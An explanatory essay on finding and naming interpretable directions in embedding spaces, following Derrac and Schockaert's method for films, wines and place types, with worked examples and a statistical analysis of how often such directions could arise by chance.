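# Named Directions in Embedding Spaces: Relative Properties and the Explanation of Model Decisions

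## Embeddings, directions and what it means to explain a decision

An embedding maps each item in a collection to a point in a space, often one with a hundred or more dimensions. The items may be films, wines, words or images. A program learns the points from data, usually so that similar items lie close together, and other programs then use them to search, recommend or classify. The coordinates are numbers without labels, so reading them doesn't explain why a classifier put a film among the horror films.

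Some researchers try to recover something readable from such spaces by looking for directions that order the items by a property people have a word for, such as how scary a film is. They then write classification rules in terms of those properties. Derrac and Schockaert (2015) set out this approach most fully in *Inducing semantic relations from conceptual spaces*, for films, wines and types of place, and offered the rules as explanations of their classifiers' decisions.

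### Films as points

Take four films in a plane, with coordinates invented for the purpose, and the vector d = (1, 2).

| Film | Point | Dot product with d | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrek 2 | (−2, −2) | −6 | 0 |
| Forrest Gump | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Alien | (3, 1) | 5 | 2 |
| The Shining | (2, 3) | 8 | 3 |

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results: d · a = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂. The Shining's score is therefore 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8. A film's rank is the number of films with a lower score. Sorted by rank, the films run from Shrek 2 up to The Shining, an order of scariness most viewers would accept. The sentence "The Shining is scarier than Alien" corresponds to The Shining having a larger dot product with d than Alien has. A relation of the form "a is more X than b" is a relative property.

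Geometrically, a film's score measures how far along the line through d the perpendicular from the film lands. Films on the same perpendicular get the same score, so a film at (6, 1) would also score 8, although it is far from The Shining and may resemble it only in scariness. Doubling d doubles every score, and shifting all the films by the same amount adds the same constant to every score. Neither changes the order of the films, which depends on the direction of d but not on its length.

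In *Hierarchical Linear Disentanglement of Data-Driven Conceptual Spaces*, Alshaikh, Bouraoui and Schockaert require that, for a named direction d, d · a < d · b "tends to hold" if b has the feature to a higher extent than a. The qualification "tends to" is appropriate. Every vector orders the films somehow, including (−3, 1), which has no name, and every such order obeys the logic of a comparative (if a is above b and b above c, then a is above c). An order can be called "scarier than" if it matches judgements that people already make, and it takes evidence to show that it does.

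The reading has limits even where the match is good. Ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, so the small step from *Alien* to *The Shining* counts the same as the large one from *Shrek 2* to *Forrest Gump*. Two scores almost never tie, so the method also ranks pairs that people would call equal. Relative attributes, the computer-vision version of the idea, have the same problem. *Just Noticeable Differences* (2015) objects that existing models assume all images can be ordered.

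Scores along different directions also can't be compared with each other. Carroll and Arabie (1980), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, make this point about preference models that represent each person as a vector and each product as a point. The order of products along one person's vector is meaningful, but comparing one product's positions along different people's vectors is not. Similarly, a map of films can support the claim that a film is scarier than *Alien*, but not that it is more scary than funny, because the length of each vector is arbitrary.

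### Why the axes mean nothing by themselves

Neither axis in the example measures scariness. The horizontal coordinate alone puts Alien above The Shining, and the vertical one ties Alien with Forrest Gump. The individual axes of an embedding normally don't measure a property like scariness.

Derrac and Schockaert build their spaces by multi-dimensional scaling (MDS), which takes a table of dissimilarities between items and looks for points whose distances match it. The usual distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. A quarter turn of the whole plane sends (x, y) to (−y, x). The Shining moves to (−3, 2) and Alien to (−1, 3), but the distance between them stays √5. The turned map fits the dissimilarities just as well as the old one, so the data give no reason to prefer either pair of axes. The scariness direction turns too, to (−2, 1), and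 The Shining still scores 8 and Alien 5.

Software has to choose some axes. By convention, classical MDS uses those along which the points spread most, and these need not have any meaning. Derrac and Schockaert report that the dimensions they obtained tend to have no intuitive meaning. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) reports the same for typical machine learning embeddings and adds that finding meaningful directions "can be a goal in itself". The visualisation tool it describes lets a user type two search terms and draws an axis from the centre of one set of matches to the centre of the other.

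Some methods, such as non-negative matrix factorisation, fix their axes. It makes each dimension a positively weighted cluster of words, which a person can often interpret. Derrac and Schockaert considered using it but decided against it because distances in the resulting space need not measure dissimilarity, and other parts of their method rely on distance.

### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists were placing meanings on named scales long before word embeddings existed. In the 1950s Charles Osgood developed the semantic differential, in which people mark where a concept falls between two opposed adjectives, such as sweet and bitter. Factor analysis, which reduces many correlated scales to a few dimensions, repeatedly produced three: evaluation (good or bad), potency and activity.

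Language models show a partial version of this structure. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compares human ratings of 301 words on 28 such scales with the positions of the same words along 28 directions in the embeddings of Google's Gemma models. The main component in the embeddings was evaluation, as in the human ratings. The second was closer to vibrancy than to potency, and "bland–savory" was among its strongest scales. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison inside Meta's Llama models. It computes a direction for each scale by averaging the vector differences between ten pairs of antonyms.

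Osgood started from scales, whereas users of MDS started with a finished map and fitted properties to it afterwards. In *On the Description of Subcultural Lexicons*, Friendly and Glucksberg (1970) asked 15 first-year and 15 final-year students at Princeton to sort 60 words for kinds of people by attributing them to people they knew. A third of the words were campus slang, such as "wonk". MDS turned the sortings into a map with two dimensions for the first-years and three for the final-years. The researchers guessed which properties the maps reflected, such as social desirability, and had other students rate every word on those properties. Multiple regression then found the weighted sum of map coordinates that best reproduced each set of ratings, and the weights are the components of a direction. The ratings correlated with the fitted directions at 0.82 to 0.92. Chance could hardly produce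 fits that close with 60 words and at most three coordinates, but it could do so far more easily in a space of a hundred dimensions.

The interpretation came from Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which the dimensions are qualities from the outset. A colour, for example, is a point with a hue, a saturation and an intensity. Qualities that belong together form a domain, such as colour or shape, and each domain has its own space. A natural concept is a convex region, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Derrac and Schockaert illustrate the theory with a plane of vehicles in which the region for motorbikes lies between those for bicycles and cars, and "more technologically advanced than" means "further to the right". They also call their own learned spaces conceptual spaces, but this is a loose use of the term because, according to Alshaikh and colleagues,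 learned embeddings lack both a division into domains and interpretable dimensions, which named directions are meant to restore.

In computer vision, the same construction arose from dissatisfaction with yes-or-no labels. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Relative Attributes*, noticed that people disagree about whether a half-smiling man is smiling but readily agree that he smiles more than one person and less than another. They therefore trained on pairs in which image i shows more of an attribute than image j. From these they sought a vector w such that w · xᵢ > w · xⱼ for as many pairs as possible, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the features of the two images.

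They also explained that an ordinary classifier is a poor substitute because training it to separate smiling from non-smiling faces constrains only the faces near the boundary, not the order of those further away. In their experiments on faces and outdoor scenes, the trained ranking captured the strength of attributes better than a classifier's score did. This raises doubts about the method of Derrac and Schockaert, whose directions come from yes-or-no classifiers. Alshaikh and colleagues, who use the same method, reply that whether a word occurs in an item's description is the most important signal available.

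Work on word vectors showed that directions of this kind can appear in spaces that nobody designed to contain them. Kim and de Marneffe (2013), in *Deriving adjectival scales from continuous space word representations*, drew a line between the vectors of two antonyms and found the nearest word at each quarter of the way. Between "furious" and "happy" they found "angry", "unhappy" and "pleased", in that order. Between "cold" and "hot" they found "mild", "warm" and "sticky", though "sticky" fits the scale less well. They then tested the scales on 125 indirect answers, such as replying "excellent" when asked whether a film was good. The program classified a reply as yes if it lay on the question word's side of the midpoint between that word and its antonym, and as no otherwise. It agreed with human annotators 72.8% of the time, compared with 60% for an earlier method.

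In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) predicted facts about countries from word vectors learned from news text. They fitted a logistic regression to the vectors for each numeric attribute of countries in the database Freebase. Such a model passes a weighted sum of the coordinates through an increasing function, so it ranks countries exactly as a direction does. On countries held out of training, the predicted rank was off by an average of 22% of the length of the list, compared with 35% for always guessing the mean. For GDP per person, the error was only 11%. Predictions of countries' numeric ISO codes, which follow a roughly alphabetical order, were worse than guessing the mean, as expected if the vectors reflect only what people write about.

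Telephone calling codes, however, came out at 12% because they follow geography. Codes beginning with 2 are in Africa, and those beginning with 4 are in western and northern Europe. A direction fitted to calling codes ranks countries well and, as far as anyone can tell, represents location.

All of this work required someone to supply the property in advance, as a pair of adjectives, a set of ratings, ordered images or a database column. Derrac and Schockaert removed that requirement by taking candidate property names from texts about the items.

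### Three meanings of "explainable"

Suppose a program has named directions for films and applies the rule "if a film is in the top tenth for *scary* and the bottom half for *hilarious*, it is a horror film". Calling its decisions explainable can mean three things.

Explaining a decision can mean that the decision procedure is readable. A rule classifier provides this kind of explanation by construction. It decides by explicit conditions, so quoting the one rule it applied reports exactly what happened. But this explanation starts at the rankings, and does not explain why the embedding placed this film so high on *scary*. The rule is also readable only as far as the word "scary" describes the ranking behind it.

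A stronger claim is that a named direction explains a decision made by an existing model. For example, a separately trained neural network might keep a film off a list for children. A researcher finds a *scary* direction in the network's internal vectors, sees that the film ranks high on it, and concludes that the network excluded the film for being scary. That explanation is faithful if the network's representation of scariness produced the decision. Finding the direction doesn't show that it did, because a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, may detect a property that plays no part in the output. To test the explanation, the researcher has to change the vectors along the direction and see whether the decision changes.

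Derrac and Schockaert imagine a wine recommender that suggests Chianti with beef carpaccio because uncooked meat usually goes with lighter wines than grilled meat does. They argue that users need such reasons to judge whether an answer is credible, since no method is perfectly accurate. This is a sensible hypothesis about users, but a fluent reason might equally lead them to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have doubted. We would need an experiment with users to find out which happens.

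### The links in the claim

The full claim, that named directions in an embedding explain a model's decisions to people, holds only if each of the following does.

1. The direction exists: some vector orders the items by the property, including items that played no part in finding it.
2. The label fits: people who know the items agree that the word describes the order, and no other property describes it better.
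3. Rules over the rankings predict well, on new items, compared with classifiers that use the raw coordinates.
4. The model uses the direction: altering an item's position along it alters the decision in the way the explanation implies.
5. People benefit: with the explanation they understand the model better, or catch more of its mistakes, than they do without it.

A rule classifier uses the direction by construction, which is a good reason to build one. For a separately trained network, the requirement that the model use the direction is usually the hardest to establish. Accurate prediction does not show that the direction's label is correct. If someone swapped the words "scary" and "hilarious" in the horror rule but left the vectors alone, the program would classify every film as before.

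## How directions are found and named without labelled properties

People rarely write sentences that compare two films. In April 2015 Derrac and Schockaert searched Google for "the shining is * than the hunger games", with the asterisk standing for any words, and got no results. A program that collected such comparisons from the web would gather very little information about films. But people write a great deal about individual films, so Derrac and Schockaert's method places each film at a point according to the words in its reviews. For a word such as "scary", it then finds the boundary that best separates the films whose reviews contain the word from those whose reviews don't. The method treats the direction perpendicular to that boundary as "scarier than".

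In 2014, Derrac and Schockaert's *Characterising Semantic Relatedness using Interpretable Directions in Conceptual Spaces* applied an earlier version of the idea to films only, in a 100-dimensional space. The 2015 paper adds wines and types of place, tries spaces of several sizes, and changes one step of the construction.

### The texts

Derrac and Schockaert began with the 50,000 films that had the most votes on IMDb. They gathered reviews of these films from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes, Amazon and an existing research collection, and kept the 15,000 films whose reviews contained the most words in total.

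The place types are categories such as "marina" or "bookstore", taken from three existing lists (GeoNames, Foursquare and OpenCYC). Place types don't have reviews of their own, so the text came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site where users attach short tags to their pictures. A photo tagged "restaurant" often also has tags such as "food" or "waiter". They collected 22.8 million photos and dropped every place type with fewer than 1,000 photos, which left 1,383 place types.

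Derrac and Schockaert built the wine space from about two million reviews of 485,179 wines. Most wines had too few reviews to be described individually, so they pooled the reviews by variety, such as Syrah or Chardonnay, and kept the 330 varieties with at least 1,000 words. Each point in the space therefore represents a large and mixed group of wines, which they give as one reason why wines were the hardest of the three domains.

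All the text about an item becomes a single bag of words, which records how often each word occurs but not the word order, so "scary" and "not scary" each add one to the count for "scary".

### From word counts to points

Raw counts would mostly show which films have long reviews and which words are common. Derrac and Schockaert replace them with positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which compares how often a word occurs with an item to how often it would occur if words were spread over the items at random:

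ppmi(e, t) = max(0, log( p(e, t) / (p(e) · p(t)) ))

Here p(e, t) is the share of all word occurrences in the collection that are term t in the text about item e. Similarly, p(e) is the share that are in the text about item e, and p(t) is the share that are term t in any text.

Suppose the collection contains a million words, 1,000 of them about *Alien*. Reviewers use "scary" 500 times, five of them about *Alien*. Then p(e, t) is 0.000005 and p(e) · p(t) is 0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005. "Scary" is used about *Alien* ten times as often as chance would predict, so its weight is log 10, or about 2.3 with natural logarithms. If reviewers use "plot" 2,000 times, twice about *Alien*, it occurs exactly as often as chance would predict, and its weight is log 1 = 0. A word that occurs less often than chance would predict has a negative logarithm, which the formula replaces with zero.

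Each item now has a long vector with one weight for every term in the collection. Derrac and Schockaert give two reasons for not looking for directions there. Most of the weights are zero, often only because no reviewer happened to use a word that would have fitted. They also need a space in which straight-line distance measures dissimilarity. So they first calculate how far apart every pair of items is, using the angle between the two weight vectors:

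ang(e, f) = (2/π) · arccos( (vₑ · v_f) / (‖vₑ‖ ‖v_f‖) )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle. Since no weight is negative, the cosine lies between 0 and 1, and so does the distance. Two films with the same words in the same proportions are at distance 0, and two films that share no weighted word are at distance 1. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and a distance of 2/3. Doubling all of a film's weights doesn't change its distances to other films.

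Multi-dimensional scaling then turns these distances into points. Derrac and Schockaert made spaces of 20, 50, 100 and 200 dimensions for each domain. A space with few dimensions can reproduce only the broad differences between items, which reduces the effect of chance differences in wording. Adding dimensions keeps finer detail but also more noise.

Singular value decomposition, the more familiar way to compress such data, also turns long word vectors into short ones. Derrac and Schockaert rejected it because it represents items as vectors to be compared by angle, so the line from one item to another has no clear meaning. In support, they cite their own comparison of the two techniques in *Enriching taxonomies of place types using Flickr* (2014). That paper concerns betweenness, where one place type lies between two others, so it is only indirect evidence about named directions.

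### One boundary for each word

The next step is to list words that might name a property. For films, Derrac and Schockaert used software that labels parts of speech to find adjectives, nouns and short phrases built on them, and kept those that occurred in the reviews of at least 100 films. They expected adjectives to name gradual properties such as "violent" and nouns to name themes. This gave 22,903 candidates. The wine reviews gave 6,385 candidates, each occurring in the reviews of at least 50 varieties. For place types, they kept all 21,833 tags that occurred with at least 50 place types.

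For each candidate word, they divided the items into those whose text contains it and those whose text doesn't, then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the two groups. An SVM is a classifier trained to find the hyperplane that separates two groups with the widest possible empty margin on either side. A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space it divides, such as a line in a plane. The direction for the word is the hyperplane's normal, the vector perpendicular to it, pointing towards the items that contain the word.

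Take six invented films in a plane, three of which have "scary" somewhere in their reviews.

| Film | Point | "Scary" in its reviews? | Dot product with (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | no | 1 |
| B | (2, 1) | no | 4 |
| C | (3, 1) | no | 5 |
| D | (4, 3) | yes | 10 |
| E | (5, 3) | yes | 11 |
| F | (6, 4) | yes | 14 |

The two groups are closest at films C and D. The step from C to D is (1, 2), and the boundary with the widest margin is perpendicular to this step, so (1, 2) is the boundary's normal. The boundary is x + 2y = 7.5, halfway between the two films. In the last column, every film without the word scores 5 or less and every film with it scores 10 or more.

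The SVM received only yes-or-no labels, but its scores put all six films in order. No label indicated that F is scarier than D. That part of the order comes from the assumption that a film further from the boundary has more of the property. In this example C and D alone determine the normal, so E and F could move anywhere in the region that scores above 10 without changing it. Parikh and Grauman pointed out this weakness in classifiers used as rankers.

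The labels can also be wrong. Suppose one reviewer of film C wrote that it was "scary how bad the acting is". C would join the group with the word, the closest pair would become B and C, and the normal would change to (1, 0). The six films would keep their order, but a film added later at (2, 5) would get the same score as B, whereas the first direction put it above E. In real data with 15,000 films, one stray remark has little effect, because no hyperplane separates the groups perfectly and the SVM allows some errors in return for a wide margin.

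However, films with more reviews collect more stray remarks. If a film has thousands of reviews, almost any common word will appear in at least one of them, so the "at least once" rule partly measures how much people have written about the film. If a film's position in the space also depends on the amount of text, some directions will point partly towards heavily reviewed films, whatever words the directions are named after.

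### Discarding words that don't fit

Every candidate gets a direction, including words that don't describe the films. To filter these out, Derrac and Schockaert assume that a word names a real direction to the extent that its hyperplane separates the items well. The points reproduce only the main differences between texts, so if the films with a word lie together on one side of the hyperplane, whatever the word stands for must have affected the distances.

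They measure the separation with Cohen's kappa, because plain accuracy is misleading for rare words. Imagine 1,000 films, 50 of which have the word. A classifier that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. Another marks 80 films, 40 of them correctly, and is also right 95% of the time, although it has clearly learned something. Kappa subtracts the agreement to be expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

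For the second classifier, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.878, so κ = (0.95 − 0.878) / 0.122, or about 0.59. For the classifier that always answers "no", chance agreement is 0.95 and κ is 0.

Of the 22,903 film terms in the 2014 version, 11,837 reached a kappa of 0.1, but only 379, fewer than one in sixty, reached 0.5. Derrac and Schockaert required this level for a term's boundary to define a main direction. They chose it after initial experiments, as a compromise between keeping enough words and modelling each one adequately.

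Kappa measures how well a hyperplane sorts the items into two groups, but the method later uses the order of the items. Derrac and Schockaert tried scoring the order by the correlation between an item's position along the direction and the number of times the word occurs in its text, but they dropped this score because the first results were less promising. Kappa is not clearly the best score for the grouping either. Ager, Kuželka and Schockaert (2018), in *Modelling Salient Features as Directions in Fine-Tuned Semantic Spaces*, sometimes got better results with plain accuracy, and they treat the choice of score as a setting to tune for each dataset.

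Derrac and Schockaert also do not describe a separate set of items for testing the hyperplanes. If they scored words on the training items, the scores will be too high. This matters little for 15,000 films in 100 dimensions, but a great deal for 330 wines in 200 dimensions, where an SVM has nearly enough freedom to separate any group of wines from the rest.

### Choosing the salient directions

Many of the remaining words mean almost the same. To get a short list of different properties, Derrac and Schockaert begin with the word that has the highest kappa. They then add one word at a time from those with a kappa of at least 0.5, always taking the word least similar to those already on the list. Formally, the i-th word is the term t with the smallest value of

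max over j < i of cos(v_tⱼ, v_t)

where v_t is the direction of t and the v_tⱼ are the directions already chosen. They stop at 2n words for a space of n dimensions, so at 200 words for 100 dimensions.

In a plane, the rule selects four words. Suppose there are five invented candidates, with "scary" at an angle of 63 degrees, "creepy" at 55, "violent" at 20, "touching" at 150 and "relaxing" at 240. The rule selects "scary" first because it has the best kappa. "Relaxing" is second because it points in almost the opposite direction, with a cosine close to −1. "Touching" is third, at roughly a right angle to both. "Violent" is last because its cosine with "scary" is 0.73, lower than the 0.99 for "creepy".

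Because the formula uses the cosine rather than its absolute value, it treats a word that points the opposite way as the most different word possible. In the example, "relaxing" adds almost no information because it ranks the films in nearly the reverse order of "scary". Some duplication is unavoidable in any case, since a space of n dimensions has only n independent directions. Derrac and Schockaert chose 2n words to allow for redundancy, because they had no guarantee that the first n would be independent.

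After the first word, kappa matters only as a threshold. Any word above 0.5 can be chosen for being unlike the others, even an odd one that few viewers would mention. For films the effect is limited, because the threshold removed most of the rejected words, and more than half of the 379 that remained were chosen to fill the 200 places.

Each chosen word then becomes the centre of a cluster. Derrac and Schockaert attach every term with a kappa of at least 0.1 to the chosen word whose direction is closest to its own, so "creepy" would join "scary". In 2014 the clusters only helped readers to interpret the chosen words. In the 2015 version they change the directions themselves, because the final direction is the average over the cluster:

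v*ᵢ = (1/|Cᵢ|) · Σ v_t, summed over the terms t in cluster Cᵢ

With vectors of equal length, "scary" and "creepy" would average to a direction at 59 degrees. Averaging makes sense if reviewers use different words for the same quality, since each word's boundary then provides some of the evidence. But the averaged direction is no longer specific to the word that names it. Thousands of terms with a kappa between 0.1 and 0.5, too low for them to form their own directions, also affect where the final directions point.

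Derrac and Schockaert don't say whether they gave the vectors equal length before averaging, but Ager and colleagues specify this in their account of the procedure. This matters because an SVM returns a longer normal when the margin is narrower, so words with narrow margins would count for more in a plain average.

The resulting directions lie at various angles to each other. *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (Amel, 2019) presents this as an alternative to learning a space whose own dimensions are interpretable. The original dimensions stay unchanged, and the interpretable directions need not align with them. Each item has 2n ranks, one for each direction, and these ranks are used to build classification rules.

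### Describing how two items differ

The word directions have a second use, for which the selection of salient directions isn't necessary. To say how item e₂ differs from item e₁, Derrac and Schockaert draw the vector from e₁ to e₂ and look for the word whose direction is closest to it:

diff(e₁, e₂; t) = cos(e₂ − e₁, v_t)

In the example, the vector from film C to film F is (6, 4) − (3, 1) = (3, 3). Its dot product with (1, 2), the direction for "scary", is 9, and the two lengths are √18 and √5, so the cosine is 9/√90, or about 0.95. If the only other word were "expensive", with the direction (2, −1), its cosine would be lower, at 3/√90, or about 0.32, so the description would be "F is scarier than C".

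A high cosine means that two films differ mainly in scariness, but the difference may be tiny. The cosine from C to D is 1, the highest possible value, although D scores only 5 points above C on the scariness direction and F scores 9 points above C. The vector from A to B, two films without the word, is parallel to the vector from C to F, so it has the same cosine.

The terms that describe a film depend on what the film is compared with. The best terms for *Alien* include "a horror film" and "horror" when it is compared with *Star Trek*, but "spaceship" and "science fiction" when it is compared with *American History X*, a drama about neo-Nazis. Similarly, "icing" and "dessert" distinguish a cupcake shop from a hobby shop, while "gift" and "handmade" distinguish it from a bagel shop. These answers are sensible, and a fixed list of features for *Alien* or cupcake shops would not give them.

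Derrac and Schockaert compared this with a simpler method that skips the space and subtracts PPMI weights, ppmi(e₂, t) − ppmi(e₁, t). Whichever film *Alien* is compared with, this method gives words like "nostromo" (the name of the spaceship) and "facehugger", which identify the film but don't describe it. The space gives more general words because a word gets a usable direction only if its boundary fits many films.

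The 2014 paper also compares the method with the Tag Genome, a database that starts with the tags users have given to films and uses a trained model to fill the gaps. When *The Blair Witch Project* is compared with *The Godfather*, the directions give "spooky", "scary" and "scarier", and the Tag Genome gives "handycam", "horror" and "fake documentary". Derrac and Schockaert judged their own method generally better at finding suitable adjectives and the Tag Genome better at finding specific nouns. A later crowd experiment compared the two more rigorously, and its result was less favourable to their method.

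The formula always returns a top term, even when no term fits. For the direction between Chardonnay and Pinot Blanc, which are both white, it returns "my husband". For Chardonnay and Merlot, a white and a red, the top terms are reasonable, such as "light straw color" and "yellow apples".

### What the directions look like

The table gives some of the salient directions that Derrac and Schockaert found, with a few of the other terms in each cluster.

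| Domain | Direction | Other terms in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Films | eerie | spooky, impending doom, dread, ominous |
| Films | touching | inspirational, warmth, dignity, heartwarming |
| Films | predictable | forgettable, unoriginal, formulaic, contrived |
| Films | vhs | laserdisc, videotape, this dvd version |
| Films | his life | his son, his quest, his guilt, a man |
| Place types | abandoned | derelict, dilapidated, vacant, ghosttown |
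| Place types | light | photography, perspective, digital, photoshop |
| Wines | smoky | bacon, cloves, velvety, chewy |
| Wines | vin | tout, bouche, sans, beaucoup |
| Wines | grape juice | not impressive, terrible, a very good price |

"Eerie", "touching" and "predictable" are the kind of qualities the method is meant to find. No one gave the program a list of them, and the clusters would make sense to anyone who has read film reviews. Databases of directors, actors and release dates don't record these qualities.

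"Vhs" and "his life" are harder to judge. Derrac and Schockaert interpret "vhs" as referring to older films, which came out on videotape, and "his life" as referring to films with a male lead. Both differences are real and clearly affect how people write about films. But "more vhs than" isn't a property anyone would recognise, and readers have to work out from the cluster what the label stands for. The 2014 paper found that this happens mostly with nouns. A direction named by a noun often needs several terms to explain it, while an adjective such as "haunting" or "gorgeous" is usually enough on its own.

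Other directions describe the texts more than the items. Among the place types, "light" groups words that photographers use, as expected from a photo site. "Vin" is a cluster of ordinary French words, so it probably ranks wine varieties by how many of their reviews are in French. Such a direction may still help a classifier, since French reviewers may favour certain wines, but it would not explain why a wine belongs in a category.

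Sometimes a direction is good but its name is poor. In a comparison of *Inception* with *Braveheart*, the method produced the name "second viewing". The same cluster contains "intriguing", "enigmatic" and "a puzzle", and Derrac and Schockaert suppose that reviewers of puzzling films often recommend seeing them twice. The direction captures one of the main properties of *Inception*, but the name obscures it. This happened because the name was chosen by taking the term with the highest kappa among those in the film's reviews. A term has a high kappa when reviewers use it consistently about the right films, and a stock phrase can score higher than the adjective a person would choose. Derrac and Schockaert suggest picking the term with the highest PPMI weight for the film, or taking cluster names from an outside source such as Wikipedia, but they don't expect either to remove the problem entirely.

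The wine space has a more serious fault. Derrac and Schockaert report that none of its directions exactly models tannin (the drying, slightly bitter quality of many reds), body or acidity, all of which a wine drinker would expect to find. Some directions do correlate with these properties, as "dark fruits" does with tannin. Terms for tannin are present but scattered across clusters. "Very tannic" is in "dark fruits", "noticeable tannins" in "fresh cherries", "moderate tannin" in "old world style" and "low tannins" in "light red color". Terms for acidity are scattered in the same way, across "light food", "bitter almonds" and "the pasta".

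Their explanation is a shortage of data, with few varieties, fewer candidate terms and less text for each item than in the other domains. That is surely part of the problem, but the yes-or-no labels probably contribute too. Reviewers mention tannins when a wine has a lot of them and also when it has surprisingly few. With at least 1,000 words on every variety, the word "tannins" may occur for nearly all the reds, so its presence is a poor guide to the amount. If so, more reviews of the same kind would make the labels even less informative, because the word would also appear for the few varieties that still lack it. The method works best for words like "eerie", which people seldom use unless the quality is there.

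### In what sense the method is unsupervised

Derrac and Schockaert (2015) say that they find the directions "in an entirely unsupervised way". *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) cites their paper as an example of work that learns interpretable dimensions from "labeled training data". Both descriptions are defensible because they apply to different parts of the procedure.

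The procedure as a whole is unsupervised in that nobody lists properties or rates items on them. Erk and Apidianaki describe the more usual approach, in which a person supplies pairs of opposite words for each property, such as "safe" and "dangerous". Their own method also uses human ratings of how dangerous each animal is. Both require more work for every new property, whereas Derrac and Schockaert could move from films to wines by changing the texts and a few thresholds.

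Each single direction, however, is learned with ordinary supervision. An SVM needs labels, and here the label is whether the word occurs in the item's text. The reviewers are in effect the annotators, though they never agreed on what "scary" means and didn't know anyone would use their words this way. Ager and colleagues likewise call their extension of the method "fully unsupervised", but describe the word counts it relies on as "a kind of weak supervision signal".

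Derrac and Schockaert also made some choices by hand: which websites to use, how common a word must be, where to set the two kappa thresholds, and to let adjectives and nouns, but not verbs, name properties. These choices determine which words can become properties, though they don't favour "eerie" over "touching". If no reviewer uses a word for some quality, no direction will be named after it. Derrac and Schockaert recognise this for abstract properties and propose taking extra terms from Wikipedia or the dictionary-like database WordNet, though a term that never occurs in the texts would need labels from another source.

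The labels are also not independent of the space, because the same reviews determine both whether a film counts as "scary" and where it is positioned. The word "scary" is one of many thousands and contributes little to that position, but words that often appear with it ("creepy", "chills", "goosebumps") contribute as well. A high kappa therefore shows that people who write "scary" also tend to write a recognisable set of other words. It does not establish that the films at the far end of the direction would frighten an audience, since reviews provide evidence of this only as far as people write about what frightened them.

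## What the mathematics does and does not guarantee

Every vector ranks every item, so a ranking alone is no evidence that a direction means anything. A match between the ranking and people's judgements is evidence only if a meaningless direction would rarely match them equally well. The chance of a meaningless direction doing so depends mostly on the number of items and the number of dimensions.

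Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the rankings that directions can produce. In his example, an art judge marks each of n paintings on d attributes and ranks them by a weighted average of the marks, which is the same as ranking them along a direction. With two attributes, the judge can put four paintings in 12 of the 24 possible orders. With n − 1 attributes or more, every order is possible. For 330 items in 200 dimensions, as in Derrac and Schockaert's largest wine space, Cover's formula allows fewer than one in 10^100 of the possible orders. If a direction exactly reproduced an independent expert's ranking of all the wines, that would be overwhelming evidence that the match was not chance.

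Rough agreement is much easier to get by chance. Suppose someone gives the 330 wines random scores and fits a direction to them by least squares. On average, the direction will explain 200/329 of the variance, or 61%, a correlation of about 0.78. For Friendly and Glucksberg's maps of student slang, the same calculation gives at most 3/59 of the variance, or a correlation of about 0.2, far below the 0.82 to 0.92 that they found.

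### How well a random word would do

Derrac and Schockaert fit their directions to yes-or-no labels, a case that Cover had dealt with in 1965. There are 2^N ways to label N points "yes" or "no", and the problem, as Orhan (2014) states it in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, is to find how many of them a hyperplane can separate perfectly. For points in d dimensions the answer is

2 · Σ C(N − 1, i), summed over i from 0 to d

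where C(N − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from N − 1. Cover's original count was for hyperplanes through the origin. Letting the hyperplane miss the origin has the same effect as adding one dimension, as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains.

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie on a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. Otherwise a hyperplane can separate fewer labellings, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes. The formula is therefore an upper limit for any set of points, which is how *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) uses it.

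Four points in a plane, no three on a line, can be given two labels in 16 ways, and the formula gives 14 that a straight line can separate. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, the other two labellings give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the other two labellings give that point one label and the remaining three points the other.

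Dividing by 2^N turns the count into a share:

share of labellings = P(Binomial(N − 1, ½) ≤ d)

This share equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For the 330 wines there are 329 tosses, and the share is exactly half at 164 dimensions. At 200 dimensions it is 99.997%, so a hyperplane could separate almost any group of wines from the rest, even one chosen at random. At 100 dimensions the share is less than one in a trillion. It is also negligible for the films and place types in every space that Derrac and Schockaert built, because there are many more items. Derrac and Schockaert don't make this calculation, but they call the problem of fitting even a 100-dimensional space to 330 wines "under-constrained".

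The figure for 100 dimensions is less reassuring than it looks. Their SVM tolerates errors, and a word needs a kappa of only 0.5 to define a main direction. A second calculation gives an idea of how far chance can go. Label the items +1 or −1 by coin toss and fit a boundary by least squares. On average, an item's own label moves its score by h = d/N in the right direction, while the labels of the other items add noise with a variance of h(1 − h). On the items used for fitting, the expected kappa is then about

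κ ≈ 2Φ(√(h / (1 − h))) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Domain | Items | 20 dimensions | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 15,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Place types | 1,383 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Wines | 330 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

For films, a random word would score far below a kappa of 0.5. For wines, a random word would typically come very close to 0.5 in 100 dimensions and easily exceed it in 200. The lower threshold of 0.1 for joining a cluster would exclude few random words in the wine spaces or the larger place-type spaces.

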